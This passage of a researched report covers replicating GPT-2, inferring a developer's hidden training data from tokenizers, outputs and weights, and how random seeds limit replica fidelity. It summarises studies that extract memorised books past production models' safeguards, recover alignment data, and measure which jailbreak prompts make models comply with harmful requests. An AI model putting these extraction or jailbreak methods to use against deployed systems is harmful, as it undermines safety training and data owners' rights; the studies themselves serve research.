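This is why changing the objective was enough. Gokaslan and Cohen could give the program whole documents instead of articles divided into fields, without changing the architecture, the vocabulary or the calculation of the loss. Starting from BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides, would have taken more work. BERT lets each position use information from later positions, which a model that writes from left to right can't do.

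The students also took the missing hyperparameters from Grover, without substantial changes. Zellers and colleagues raised the learning rate to 0.0001 over the first 10,000 steps and then lowered it. They used 512 passages of 1,024 tokens per step, as in OpenAI's paper, and trained their largest model for 800,000 steps, or about 420 billion tokens. This was roughly 20 passes through their news data. The students could not know whether OpenAI had used a similar learning rate, but they knew that these settings worked for a model of the same size and architecture.

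The students valued the computing for a training run at about $50,000, although Google donated it. Zellers and colleagues put the cost of training the largest Grover model at $25,000. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has estimated that OpenAI's own run cost about $43,000, and that a run reaching a slightly better benchmark score cost about $73 in January 2026, as Willison notes in *13 posts tagged "gpt-2"*. On these figures, the students saved nothing on the training run itself, but they avoided the cost of finding out which design and settings worked.

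Grover also provides some evidence of how much the training data matters. Zellers and colleagues compared it with GPT-2 models that had the same architecture and number of weights, testing them on news articles from April 2019. Grover's perplexity was more than 5 points lower at both sizes they compared, possibly because WebText contains much besides news. They also trained models to distinguish human-written articles from articles by the largest Grover. The middle-sized Grover was right 79.5% of the time and the GPT-2 model of the same size 70.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Two models can thus share an architecture and a vocabulary and still behave quite differently. OpenWebText is far closer to WebText than Grover's news collection is, so the difference between OpenGPT-2 and its target should be smaller, but these tests don't show how much smaller.

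### Leahy's weaker rebuild

Google also donated the computing for Leahy's attempt. Leahy (2019), in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, reported using a cluster of Google's machine-learning chips for about a week and judged the cluster more powerful than the one OpenAI had used. The project took around 200 hours of work and 600 to 800 euros for preparing the data and testing the code.

After the mix-up of training and test data, Leahy published corrected figures in *Addendum*. The table compares them with GPT-2's. WikiText2 consists of Wikipedia articles, and PTB, the Penn Treebank, is mostly newspaper text. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when a person would need at least 50 tokens of context to do so.

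| Model | Weights | WikiText2 | LAMBADA | PTB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-2, as given in *Addendum* | 1.5 billion | 18.67 | 8.63 | 36.51 |
| Smallest GPT-2, as given by Radford and colleagues | 0.12 billion | 29.41 | 35.13 | 65.85 |
| Leahy's rebuild | 1.5 billion | 43.79 | 109.47 | 202.29 |

Leahy's model did worse on all three tests than a version of GPT-2 with less than a tenth as many weights. On LAMBADA, its perplexity was about 12.7 times that of the largest GPT-2. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the correct words, so Leahy's model typically gave the correct word less than a twelfth of the probability that the largest GPT-2 gave it. Its predictions were therefore not a close copy of GPT-2's, at least on these texts.

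Leahy blamed differences in the training setup and the hyperparameters. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* has a list of them:

- OpenAI had not said how it changed the learning rate during training, or how it used *dropout*, a technique that switches off random parts of a model during training so that it doesn't depend too much on any one of them.
- Leahy used a different *optimizer*, the rule that turns the loss into changes in the weights. Adam, a common choice, needed too much memory on the available machines, so Leahy used a more economical one called Adafactor.
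- The dataset came from newer Reddit links than OpenAI's, and Leahy extracted the text with Newspaper alone.
- Leahy guessed that OpenAI had joined documents end to end with a marker between them. As what the post calls "artistic freedom", the program also picked only texts of at least 512 tokens 70% of the time.

Leahy did not test these causes one at a time, but the work at Brown makes two of them less likely. Zellers and colleagues trained Grover with Adafactor, and the Brown students kept Grover's settings almost unchanged. The students also used Newspaper without Dragnet. If their model did come close to GPT-2, neither Adafactor nor the lack of Dragnet is enough to explain Leahy's result. The remaining possible causes are the learning rate, dropout, the preference for long texts, and errors that Leahy had not noticed. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two projects differed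 in many ways and each ran its own evaluation.

Because OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, replicators could check their work against the smallest model, which anyone could download, while the largest was still private. Leahy had also trained a version of the smallest model and described it as weaker than OpenAI's. A replicator who can't match the small model has a good reason to look for mistakes before training one more than ten times the size.

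By the time of *Addendum*, Leahy believed the faults were known and easy to fix, but decided not to continue the work or release the model. Leahy thought the rebuild might still have been a useful starting point, because further training could turn it into a stronger model for less than the cost of starting over.

### How close OpenGPT-2 came

Gokaslan and colleagues reported that OpenGPT-2 and GPT-2 had "similar perplexities over most datasets", despite the differences in their training data. This is the main evidence that the two models were close, but it is weak.

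Even as a comparison of quality, the claim depends on details of the evaluation. Many standard test sets contain oddly formatted text, such as text with punctuation split off from words. Radford and colleagues undid some of this formatting before testing GPT-2, which lowered its perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. The gap between the second-smallest GPT-2 and the largest on WikiText2 is 4.4 points, so an outsider who prepared the test text differently could easily see a gap that wasn't there or miss a real one. The students tried several times to ask OpenAI about the evaluation and details of the model, without success.

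Other descriptions of the rebuild add little. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) call it "a similar model to GPT-2" in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, a report from OpenAI and its partners, but give no measure of similarity. MITRE's later remark about similar performance on most datasets nearly repeats the students' own sentence. OpenAI said in August 2019 that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but did not say how close any had come.

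The students had already published their model's weights when OpenAI released those of the largest GPT-2 in November 2019, making a direct comparison possible. The two models share a tokenizer, so anyone with enough computing power could measure their top-token agreement or KL divergence. No such comparison is known.

MITRE's remark about lower fidelity is therefore plausible but unproven. OpenGPT-2 had different training data, a borrowed learning rate and a different random seed, and any of these would change its outputs. Later rebuilds of the smallest GPT-2 suggest that matching the original on one test doesn't mean matching it on others. In *Reproducing GPT2 125M*, suzyahyah (2025) matched the original on a multiple-choice test of common sense but not in perplexity on WikiText. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas (2026) found his rebuilds worse than the original at following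 instructions. Of the two full-size rebuilds from 2019, only Leahy's has published figures that demonstrate low fidelity, and MITRE's example was OpenGPT-2.

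## Inferring the training details a developer withholds

OpenAI kept WebText private but described how it had chosen the pages, which was enough for two students to build a substitute. Replicators today usually have less information. According to *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the developers of the strongest models rarely share their training data or important details of how they built it. Outsiders can still infer some of this information from the tokenizer, the text a model writes and, if they are released, the weights.

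### From the tokenizer

The tokenizer requires the least access, since developers often publish it even for closed models so that customers can estimate what a query will cost. Most current tokenizers are built with byte-pair encoding. A program splits the training text into single bytes (roughly, characters), counts every pair of neighbors, and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It then recounts and merges again, tens of thousands of times. The finished tokenizer lists the merges in order, so each entry records which pair was the most frequent in the developer's text at that point.

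Suppose a developer trained a tokenizer on a mixture of English and code, and only three pairs were frequent enough to matter. An outsider counts them in samples of each kind of text:

| Pair | Per 1,000 characters of English | Per 1,000 characters of code |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 30 | 10 |
| i + n | 20 | 10 |
| space + space | 0 | 40 |

Let $\alpha$ be the share of code. In the mixture, "th" occurs $30 - 20\alpha$ times per 1,000 characters, "in" occurs $20 - 10\alpha$ times and the double space occurs $40\alpha$ times. If the first merge is "th", then $30 - 20\alpha \ge 40\alpha$, so code makes up at most 50% of the text. If the second merge is the double space, then $40\alpha \ge 20 - 10\alpha$, so code makes up at least 40%. Together, the two merges place the share between 40% and 50%.

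With more categories, $\alpha_i$ is the share of category $i$, and $c_{i,p}^{(t)}$ is how often pair $p$ occurs in a sample of that category once the program has applied the first $t-1$ merges. If the $t$-th merge on the list is $m^{(t)}$, then

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,m^{(t)}}^{(t)} \;\ge\; \sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,p}^{(t)} \quad \text{for every other pair } p.$$

The outsider's samples aren't the developer's actual text, so some of these inequalities will contradict each other. Hayase and colleagues therefore use linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find the shares that violate the inequalities by the smallest total amount.

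For each setting, they trained 100 tokenizers on known mixtures and tested the method on them. They reported errors on a logarithmic scale. The table converts these errors into the typical error in one category's share, in percentage points.

| Mixture | Random guess | Inferred from the merges |
|---|---|---|
| 5 natural languages | 20 | 0.02 |
| 5 programming languages | 20 | 0.06 |
| 5 domains (web, books, Wikipedia, academic papers, code) | 20 | 1.3 |
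| 10 natural languages | 12 | 0.015 |
| 10 natural languages, with samples from a different source | 12 | 1.7 |

In the last row, the tokenizers were trained on web text but the samples came from Wikipedia, and the error was more than 100 times larger than with matching samples. Someone studying a commercial tokenizer is closer to this case, because they don't know exactly which web pages or books the developer used.

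Hayase and colleagues estimated that the text behind GPT-2's tokenizer was 99.1% English. They also estimated that code made up 62.6% of the text behind GPT-3.5's tokenizer, and that languages other than English made up 39.0% of the text behind GPT-4o's. The estimates for languages and code are probably the most reliable, because these kinds of text differ so much in their common pairs. They also attributed 15.4% of GPT-2's tokenizer text to books, although WebText was supposed to consist of web pages. OpenAI did find some books in WebText, but pages that Reddit users liked may also read more like books than the average web page.

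A bigger problem is that the tokenizer's training text may not be the model's. For LLaMA, a 2023 model from Meta, Hayase and colleagues inferred 23.1% books and 11.3% web text, but Meta had reported 4.5% books and 82% web text for the model itself. They suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), however, lists LLaMA's own pretraining data as the source of its tokenizer. If that is right, the estimate is very wrong. In some other models, "glitch tokens" that cause erratic output are clearer evidence of a mismatch. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes them as strings common enough in the tokenizer's text to get a token but too rare in the model's text for the model to learn what they mean.

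Developers also reuse each other's tokenizers. Meta built Llama 3's by adding 27,744 merges to the 100,000 in GPT-3.5's, so most of Llama 3's merge list reflects OpenAI's data. The students who built OpenGPT-2 used OpenAI's tokenizer, so this method would give the composition of OpenAI's WebText, not of the OpenWebText data they trained on.

More recent methods get finer detail from the same file. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, estimated how often each individual token occurred. Tokens from earlier merges tend to be more frequent, and the relationship has a similar shape across languages and subjects, so the researchers could learn it from public text. They tested their method on SmolLM, whose developers had published its training data. Their estimates of the shares of the data's three components had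 an average relative error of about 6%, compared with 9.1% for Hayase and colleagues' method. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, found that rare tokens are more informative than merge order about whether a tokenizer was trained on a particular dataset.

### From the text a model writes

An outsider who can query a model can look for its training mixture in what it writes. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, prompted models with neutral text and used a classifier to sort the results into categories such as web, books and code. The classifier makes mistakes, so they measured its error rates on text of known origin and corrected for them. For example, suppose it recognizes 90% of book text but also labels 20% of web text as books. If it labels 34% of a model's output as books, the true share $b$ satisfies

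$$0.9\,b + 0.2\,(1-b) = 0.34,$$

so $b$ is 20%.

Each estimate's score is its overlap with the published mixture, calculated by taking the smaller of the true and estimated shares in each category and adding these up. The overlap was 79–95% for four models with six broad categories, 62–66% for three models with 17 categories, and 30% for a code model with 87 programming languages.

The high scores overstate the method's accuracy, because web text dominates most of these mixtures. OLMo-2, an open model, was trained on 95.5% web text by this classification. A guess of 100% web text would have had an overlap of 95.5%, higher than the 89.2% for Luo and colleagues' estimate. For its successor, OLMo-3, they estimated 3.4% books when the true figure was 12.6%, and 8.3% Wikipedia when it was 0.04%, yet the overlap was 86.4%. The method is better at finding the largest component than at measuring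 the small ones, which a replicator might care about more.

The choice of prompts also affects the overlap, which fell from 94.5% to 22.7% for one small model when the prompts asked for explanatory writing. Luo and colleagues also warn that training a model to be a chat assistant may change what it writes by default, which would make the method less dependable for most commercial services. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes another approach that combines a model's output with a formula for how the loss on each kind of text depends on the mixture.

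A model's output sometimes contains text from its training data, because models memorize portions of that data, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) explains. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues described how to recover such text at scale, including from production models. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered varying amounts of book text from four commercial models despite the models' safeguards.

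A long memorized passage is good evidence that the developer's data contained that text or a copy of it, but it is little evidence of how much similar text there was. Output that matches a known text is not always memorized, since a capable model can predict stock phrases or repeat text from the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) recommends comparing the suspected training text with similar text that can't have been in the data. If the model reproduces both equally well, the match is not evidence of memorization.

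The most useful text for a replicator to recover may be the small, carefully chosen datasets that turn a general model into an assistant. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) generated a million samples from OLMo 2 by prompting it with only the formatting that comes before a user's message. Developers usually introduce this formatting late in training, so the model tends to continue with text like the examples it saw then. Many samples were very close to real training examples, such as the same mathematics question with different answer options.

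Barbero and colleagues counted matches by using a separate model to score how similar two texts were in meaning. They estimate that comparing the texts character by character would have missed at least nine out of ten matches. Their count depends on a threshold they chose by hand, and they could check the matches only because OLMo 2's developers had published the training data. With a closed model, an outsider might recover a realistic example and never know whether it came from the training data.

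They also trained a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 of the recovered examples, which substituted fairly well for the original data. The model scored within five percentage points of one trained on the original data on seven of eight benchmarks, but 16 points lower on a test of following instructions.

This experiment also combines replication and extraction. Barbero and colleagues recovered part of a training recipe, as a replicator would want to, but did so by training on the target's outputs, which is extraction. They point out that in ordinary distillation too, if some of a model's answers repeat its training data, anyone who trains on those answers is partly training on the original dataset. Someone who used the outputs only to estimate proportions, and gathered the text elsewhere, would be closer to replication but would still need to query the target.

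### From published weights

Many developers release the weights of both a base model and a *fine-tuned* version, which they made by training the base model further. The difference between the two sets of weights is the combined effect of every fine-tuning step. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, used this difference to search a public collection for documents that would have a similar effect on the base model's weights.

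Let $\theta_0$ be the base weights, $\theta_f$ the final weights and $u(x)$ the change that one training step on document $x$ would make to the base weights. The aim is to choose a set of documents $B$ that makes

$$\sum_{x \in B} u(x) \cdot (\theta_f - \theta_0)$$

as large as possible. The product is large and positive when a document pushes the weights towards their final values, and negative when it pushes them away.

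Choosing the documents with the highest individual scores worked badly because they were often near-duplicates. On a test with news articles, a model trained on them was right 48% of the time, compared with 66% for documents chosen at random. Morris and colleagues therefore picked documents one at a time, accounting for the combined effect of those already chosen. They also repeated the calculation at points on a straight line between $\theta_0$ and $\theta_f$, as a stand-in for the intermediate weights that developers rarely publish.

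The target in the main experiments was a mid-sized GPT-2 fine-tuned to classify text. Morris and colleagues took 10,000 Wikipedia passages, labeled them with the target's answers, selected 1,000 and trained a new model on those. The last column shows how much of the gap their method closed between training on random passages and training on the original data.

| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Original data | Gap closed |
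|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 news topics | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% | 64% |
| DBPedia, 14 subject categories | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% | 41% |
| IMDB, positive or negative film reviews | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% | 33% |

They also tried the method on Llama 3.2 models fine-tuned on web documents. For the version with 3 billion weights, the selected documents lowered perplexity from 3.31 to 2.30, compared with 2.01 for the original data. For the version with 1 billion weights, choosing the documents with the lowest perplexity did almost as well as the method (2.63 against 2.61), so using the weight difference added little.

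Morris and colleagues assumed that the outsider knows which optimizer the developer used. This didn't matter much, since selection still beat random choice when they retrained with a different optimizer. But the outsider does need the base weights. For a model's original training, these would be the random weights it started from, which developers hardly ever release. The method therefore applies to fine-tuning and not to reconstructing a pretraining dataset like WebText.

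The selected documents are also substitutes for the original data. A Wikipedia passage about an election can help teach a model to recognize political news even if the original model wasn't trained on it. The substitutes resemble the original data only slightly more than random documents do. On a measure of distance between datasets, where lower is closer, the passages selected for AG News scored 1.07 and random passages scored 1.11. In a separate check, Morris and colleagues replaced all the recovered data with genuine examples, and the distance fell to 0.685.

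Other methods estimate the proportions of different kinds of training data from a model's weights. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) infers how much of each category a developer used in fine-tuning. For a small GPT-2, its average error was 10.4 percentage points per category, compared with 15.4 for assuming equal shares. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) predicts the full training mixture, but for models with 90,000 to 150,000 weights, about a ten-thousandth the size of the largest GPT-2. The predictor also has to be trained on many models whose mixtures are already known, which would be very expensive at a larger scale.

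Finding out what a model learned from fine-tuning may be easier than identifying the texts used. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the base and fine-tuned models' scores for each possible next token to find the tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) presents an add-on that lets a fine-tuned model describe in words how fine-tuning changed it. A replicator could use such descriptions to decide what kind of data to collect.

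### What remains hidden

All of these methods recover proportions, samples or substitutes, not the corpus itself. Two collections can both be 80% web text and 20% code without sharing a single document.

Private data is especially hard to infer because most of the methods rely on comparisons with public examples. Hayase and colleagues need a sample of each category, Luo and colleagues need a fixed list of categories, and Morris and colleagues can only select documents they already have. If a developer bought a publisher's archive, the first two methods might count it as books, and the third might find public articles with a similar effect on the model. Memorized passages could expose parts of the archive, but anyone without access to it would have trouble confirming them.

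Synthetic data, which is text written by other models, can go unnoticed in the same way. About 11% of SmolLM's corpus is Cosmopedia, a synthetic dataset. Zhang and colleagues used Wikipedia articles and scientific papers in its place and still estimated the shares fairly well. An outsider could therefore get the proportion right without knowing that the text was synthetic or which model and prompts produced it.

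Outsiders can recover some of the data used in reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers. Barbero and colleagues recovered some training questions word for word from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained this way on public mathematics problems. This surprised them because reinforcement learning doesn't directly teach a model to write the questions. They then extracted 57,000 questions and answers from a similar model. Training on these gave about the same scores on four mathematics benchmarks as training on the original problems.

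Training details are easier to infer for mathematics, because an outsider can guess that the developer rewarded correct final answers. For a model that learned to operate software, the outsider would also need to work out the simulated environment and the program that judged success. The model doesn't learn to write out either one, so recovering the task descriptions would leave much of the training unexplained.

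Most of the hyperparameters are also missing. Output probabilities can reveal some of a model's dimensions, but none of the methods above recovers how the developer changed the learning rate during training or whether it used dropout. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) notes that weights reflect how the optimization went, so some of this information may be recoverable in principle. Until someone recovers it, a replicator with nearly the right data could still end up with a model as weak as Leahy's. The learning rate and dropout are among the likely causes of that model's weakness.

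## Why retraining from the same recipe gives a different model

If a replicator had everything in the target's training recipe except the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data, the new model would end up with different weights. Even with the seed, the weights might differ, because the graphics processors (GPUs) used for training don't always add numbers in the same order. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because rounding removes each 0.004, but adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01. Real rounding errors are far smaller, but they can grow because each training step starts from the result of the last one.

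### The 93.4% figure

Jagielski and colleagues tested how much chance alone limits fidelity. They trained a target on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in ten classes, and used it to label a dataset. They then trained copies on those labels. They fixed the initial weights, the data order, both or neither, and left the GPU's rounding uncontrolled. They ran each case ten times and measured how often the models agreed on ordinary test images, on images altered to mislead the target, and on random noise.

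| What the runs shared | Test images | Altered images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Data order only | 93.2% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Initial weights only | 93.1% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
| Neither | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |

Fixing both seeds made almost no difference to agreement on ordinary images, since rounding alone lowered it to 93.7%. On altered images, fixing both seeds raised agreement by 6.5 percentage points.

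The models were right on about 90% of the test images. If two equally accurate models disagree on 6.6% of images, each can be wrong while the other is right on at most 3.3% of them. At least two thirds of each model's mistakes are therefore on images that the other model also gets wrong, so most of their mistakes were not due to chance. Jagielski and colleagues found that agreement was easiest to achieve on images typical of their class.

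Jagielski and colleagues concluded that even an attacker with the target's exact training set could not exceed a fidelity of about 93.4%. Foerster and colleagues later cited this as the maximum for a copier who knows all the data and hyperparameters. But the figure comes from one small image classifier, and the copies learned from the target's labels, so the experiment did not rerun the target's own training. The limit also depends on the task. In another experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, a copy of a classifier for photographs of house numbers agreed with its target on 97.6% of test images.

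Rounding does not always make runs differ. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, trained a GPT-2-style model with 163 million weights, then ran the same code with the same seed on another rented machine more than a month later. The two runs produced bit-for-bit identical weight files.

### Scores, answers and probabilities

An outsider normally won't know the seed, so comparing runs with different seeds is more useful. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) did this in *PolyPythias*, using Pythia, a family of language models whose developers had published the data and settings. They trained nine new models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. With the originals, they had ten models per size, which differed only in their initial weights and in how the program shuffled the data into batches.

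Scores on multiple-choice benchmarks were mostly similar from seed to seed, but individual answers often differed. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5. With four equally popular options, $p_e$ is 0.25, so a kappa of 0.5 means the models give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

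Two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, had sudden jumps in loss and ended with unusually low scores. A replicator who can afford only one run might get a run like these, and would have trouble telling bad luck from a wrong setting. Bad luck is a less likely explanation for Leahy's weak GPT-2 rebuild, because Leahy's smaller model was also worse than OpenAI's.

Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three models with 3 billion weights had average benchmark scores between 54.0 and 54.5, but their scores on a grammar test spanned 1.6 points. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly between seeds for models with 1.3 billion weights, even when the data order was fixed. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was relatively stable, as was accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which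 a model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage. An average over many benchmarks can therefore vary less than the individual scores behind it.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the KL divergence between the predicted probabilities of Pythia models with different seeds at many points in training. Up to about step 256, the models became more alike as they learned how common each token is. From then until about step 2,000, they started using context and moved apart, even though they were all getting better at predicting text. After that they slowly grew more alike again, and larger models did so faster. The smallest models ended up about as far apart as they had begun.

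After training, the models agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare tokens, they disagreed more than untrained models, which all give every token nearly the same probability. A comparison averaged over ordinary text can hide this disagreement because it gives rare tokens little weight. The largest model in this comparison had only 410 million weights, and chance may matter less in today's much larger models.

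Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, compared the distance between models trained with different random seeds with other distances between models. They estimated divergences from the probabilities the models gave to 10,000 texts, and expressed them in bits per byte so that models with different tokenizers could be compared.

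| Models compared | Divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Pythia with 410 million weights, different seeds | about 0.1 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| A base model and its fine-tuned version | 0.40 (median) |
| Two random models of the same type | 0.95 (median) |
| Two random models of any type | 2.2 (median) |

Kishino and colleagues left out the two failed runs, so the first row covers only runs that trained normally. If a token has about four bytes, 0.1 bits per byte is roughly 0.3 nats per token, about four times the divergence of copy R in the earlier example. Two runs of the same recipe are close by the standards of language models, but far from identical.

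This distance is also a fair standard for judging a replica, because the target is only one of the models its recipe could have produced. If a copy is no further from the target than a second run by the developer would be, the replicator has done about as well as anyone could expect without the seed.

### Neurons and rare behavior

The models match less closely on the inside. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five independently trained versions of the smallest GPT-2. They recorded how strongly each neuron responded to 5 million tokens, then looked for the neuron in another model with the most closely correlated responses. They counted a neuron as shared if this correlation was at least 0.5 higher than a random baseline. Only 5.7% of neurons qualified, or 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4. The shared neurons seem important, since switching them off changed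 the models' predictions more than switching off the others did.

Coarser features are more consistent across training runs. Van der Wal and colleagues found that information about grammar and meaning developed similarly across seeds, and *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes very similar large-scale structure in four small models. Someone who studied a replica's internals could therefore learn about the target's general organization, but would have little reason to expect a particular neuron to have the same function in both.

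Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied compliance with harmful requests. They started with models with 1 billion weights, pretrained on 25 different datasets with three seeds per dataset. They safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, which made 150 models. They then gave each model about 3,200 prompts designed to get around safety training, 20 times each, and recorded how often it failed to refuse.

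Across prompts, the failure rates of two models from the same pretraining run had an average correlation of 0.984, after correcting for the noise from having only 20 tries. The average was 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same data and 0.779 for models from separate runs on different data. Having the target's exact data would therefore have brought a replicator only slightly closer to the target in which prompts it failed on. This may partly be because all the models had the same architecture and safety training, which an outsider might not be able to match.

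The data mattered more for *how often* a model failed overall, accounting for an estimated 49% of the variation between models, although the uncertainty was large (12% to 70%). Broad weaknesses also carried over between runs on the same data. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 93% as often on a model from another run. But some of the prompts followed one of 91 patterns, and only 27% of pairs of models from different runs on the same data had the same most effective pattern.

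Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed and the same initial weights, but on different GPUs from those the original developers used. The new models agreed with the original, and with each other, barely more than models with different seeds did. Thomas's identical files show that exact repetition is possible, but knowing the seed doesn't guarantee it.

### Copies that share their starting weights

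The correlation of 0.984 shows how similar two models from the same pretrained model can be. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a stranger effect of a shared starting point. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a "student" model on those lists. The student then named the owl as its favorite animal much more often than before, although the lists had no visible connection to owls. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

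Cloud and colleagues found something similar in a small classifier for handwritten digits. The student trained only on extra outputs, unrelated to recognizing digits, that the teacher produced in response to random noise. It still learned to recognize many digits, but only if it started from the same random weights as the teacher. They also proved that when both start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs.

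An independently trained replica does not share the target's starting weights. If its owner later trained it on the target's answers, it would probably pick up what the answers express, but not traits that don't show in the text. This changes if the target's developer started from a public base model, because the replica's owner can then start from the same one.

### Two attempts at the smallest GPT-2

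Replicators usually lack the seed and some of the data and settings, so they can't easily tell which of these caused a difference. In July 2025, suzyahyah trained a model with the same architecture as the smallest GPT-2 and ran the same tests on both. The new model scored 28.8% on HellaSwag and OpenAI's scored 28.7%. But the new model's perplexity on WikiText was worse, at 52.1 compared with 42.5, and it also did worse on LAMBADA.

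The match on HellaSwag is weak evidence that the models are alike. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%, and two models with these scores could in principle disagree on every question. The training data is another reason for doubt, because the data more like GPT-2's own gave a score further from GPT-2's on this test. The matching model was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, while a model trained on OpenWebText, the students' substitute for GPT-2's data, scored only 27.5%.

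The perplexity gap, however, is probably too large to be due to chance. When Thomas trained the same model with three seeds, the losses corresponded to perplexities between 38.6 and 40.1, a spread of about 4%. The gap in suzyahyah's comparison was 23%. The tests were different, but *Physics of Language Models* also found perplexity fairly stable between seeds. suzyahyah could not tell whether the data or the hyperparameters caused the gap.

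Several of Thomas's later models had a lower loss than OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 on held-out web text. But after Thomas fine-tuned all the models on examples of instructions and answers, OpenAI's model got higher marks for its answers to new instructions. GPT 5.5, a much newer OpenAI model, marked the answers out of 100. The loss comparison should have favored Thomas's models, because the test text came from the same collection as their training data. They also had more weights, 163 million to OpenAI's 124 million.

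In a July 2026 series of posts, Thomas considered three explanations:

- **Dropout.** The one model in a group of three that had used dropout did badly at first, so Thomas set this explanation aside. Thomas then found a bug that had kept the evaluation from restoring the best version of each fine-tuned model. After the fix, the dropout model rose from 15th to 8th of 16, which weakened the evidence against dropout. OpenAI's models stayed in the first two places.
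- **Data quality.** Models trained on FineWeb-Edu followed instructions better than their loss suggested, so better data might help. Thomas doubted that this was the whole explanation, because GPT-2 had also done well at predicting ordinary web text.
- **Length of training.** OpenAI may have trained for much longer. Thomas estimated that it went through WebText about 42 times, though the estimate is shaky.

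Thomas tested the last explanation by doubling the amount of training, once with new text and once by going through the same text twice.

| Model | Test loss | Instruction score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 | 3.500 | 25.66 |
| Thomas's best at instructions | 3.420 | 20.25 |
| Doubled training, new text | 3.325 | 18.75 |
| Doubled training, repeated text | 3.326 | 18.45 |

The extra training clearly lowered the loss but had little or no effect on the instruction score. GPT 5.5's scores for the same answers vary by about a point each time it marks them, so the small differences between Thomas's models are weak evidence that one is better than another. Thomas called the result inconclusive. WebText probably had about 10 billion tokens, so 42 passes over it would be about 420 billion. Thomas's longer runs covered less than 2% of that.

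Chance is unlikely to explain the gap here, because all 16 of Thomas's models scored lower than OpenAI's, including some trained on different data or with different settings. More likely, they all lacked something in OpenAI's data or settings that helps with following instructions but has little effect on loss. If so, Thomas could not have found the problem by checking the loss alone, the check most replicators rely on.

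### What more information would fix

Knowing the settings would mainly improve a copy's quality. In Thomas's earlier experiments, changing the learning rate and varying it during training lowered the loss by 0.09, and removing dropout lowered it by 0.05. The standard deviation between seeds was only about 0.015. The baseline model's loss was 0.19 higher than that of OpenAI's smallest GPT-2, a gap far too large for a lucky seed to close. A developer who publishes the learning rate schedule therefore helps a replicator avoid mistakes that can raise the loss several times as much as an unlucky seed would.

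Access to the exact training data would remove another source of error, which estimates of the data's composition can only reduce. How much this would help depends on what the copy is for. If Chang and colleagues' results hold more widely, the right data would help a replicator match how often the original model misbehaves, but would help much less in matching which prompts make it misbehave.

Chance is the hardest source of difference to remove. Publishing the seed helps only if the replicator can also repeat the calculations exactly, which may require the same software and the same type of hardware. A replicator who can't do that could, with enough money, train many models from the same recipe and compare their answers. The target would probably give any answer that all of them gave, but where they disagreed, the replicator would have to query the target, because training more models wouldn't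 show which answer was the target's.

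## Extraction: copying a model from its answers

The same training recipe can produce many different models. The target's answers can show which one the developer ended up with, at least for the questions someone asks it. In *direct recovery*, an outsider treats the answers as equations and solves them for the target's weights. In *learning-based extraction*, the outsider trains a new model on the answers. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI services, makes much the same division, between "exact extraction" and "functional imitation".

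Direct recovery has produced nearly perfect copies of small networks but only fragments of commercial language models. Training a new model on the target's answers works at any scale, but the copies usually match the target less closely, and the people who make them often don't measure how closely.
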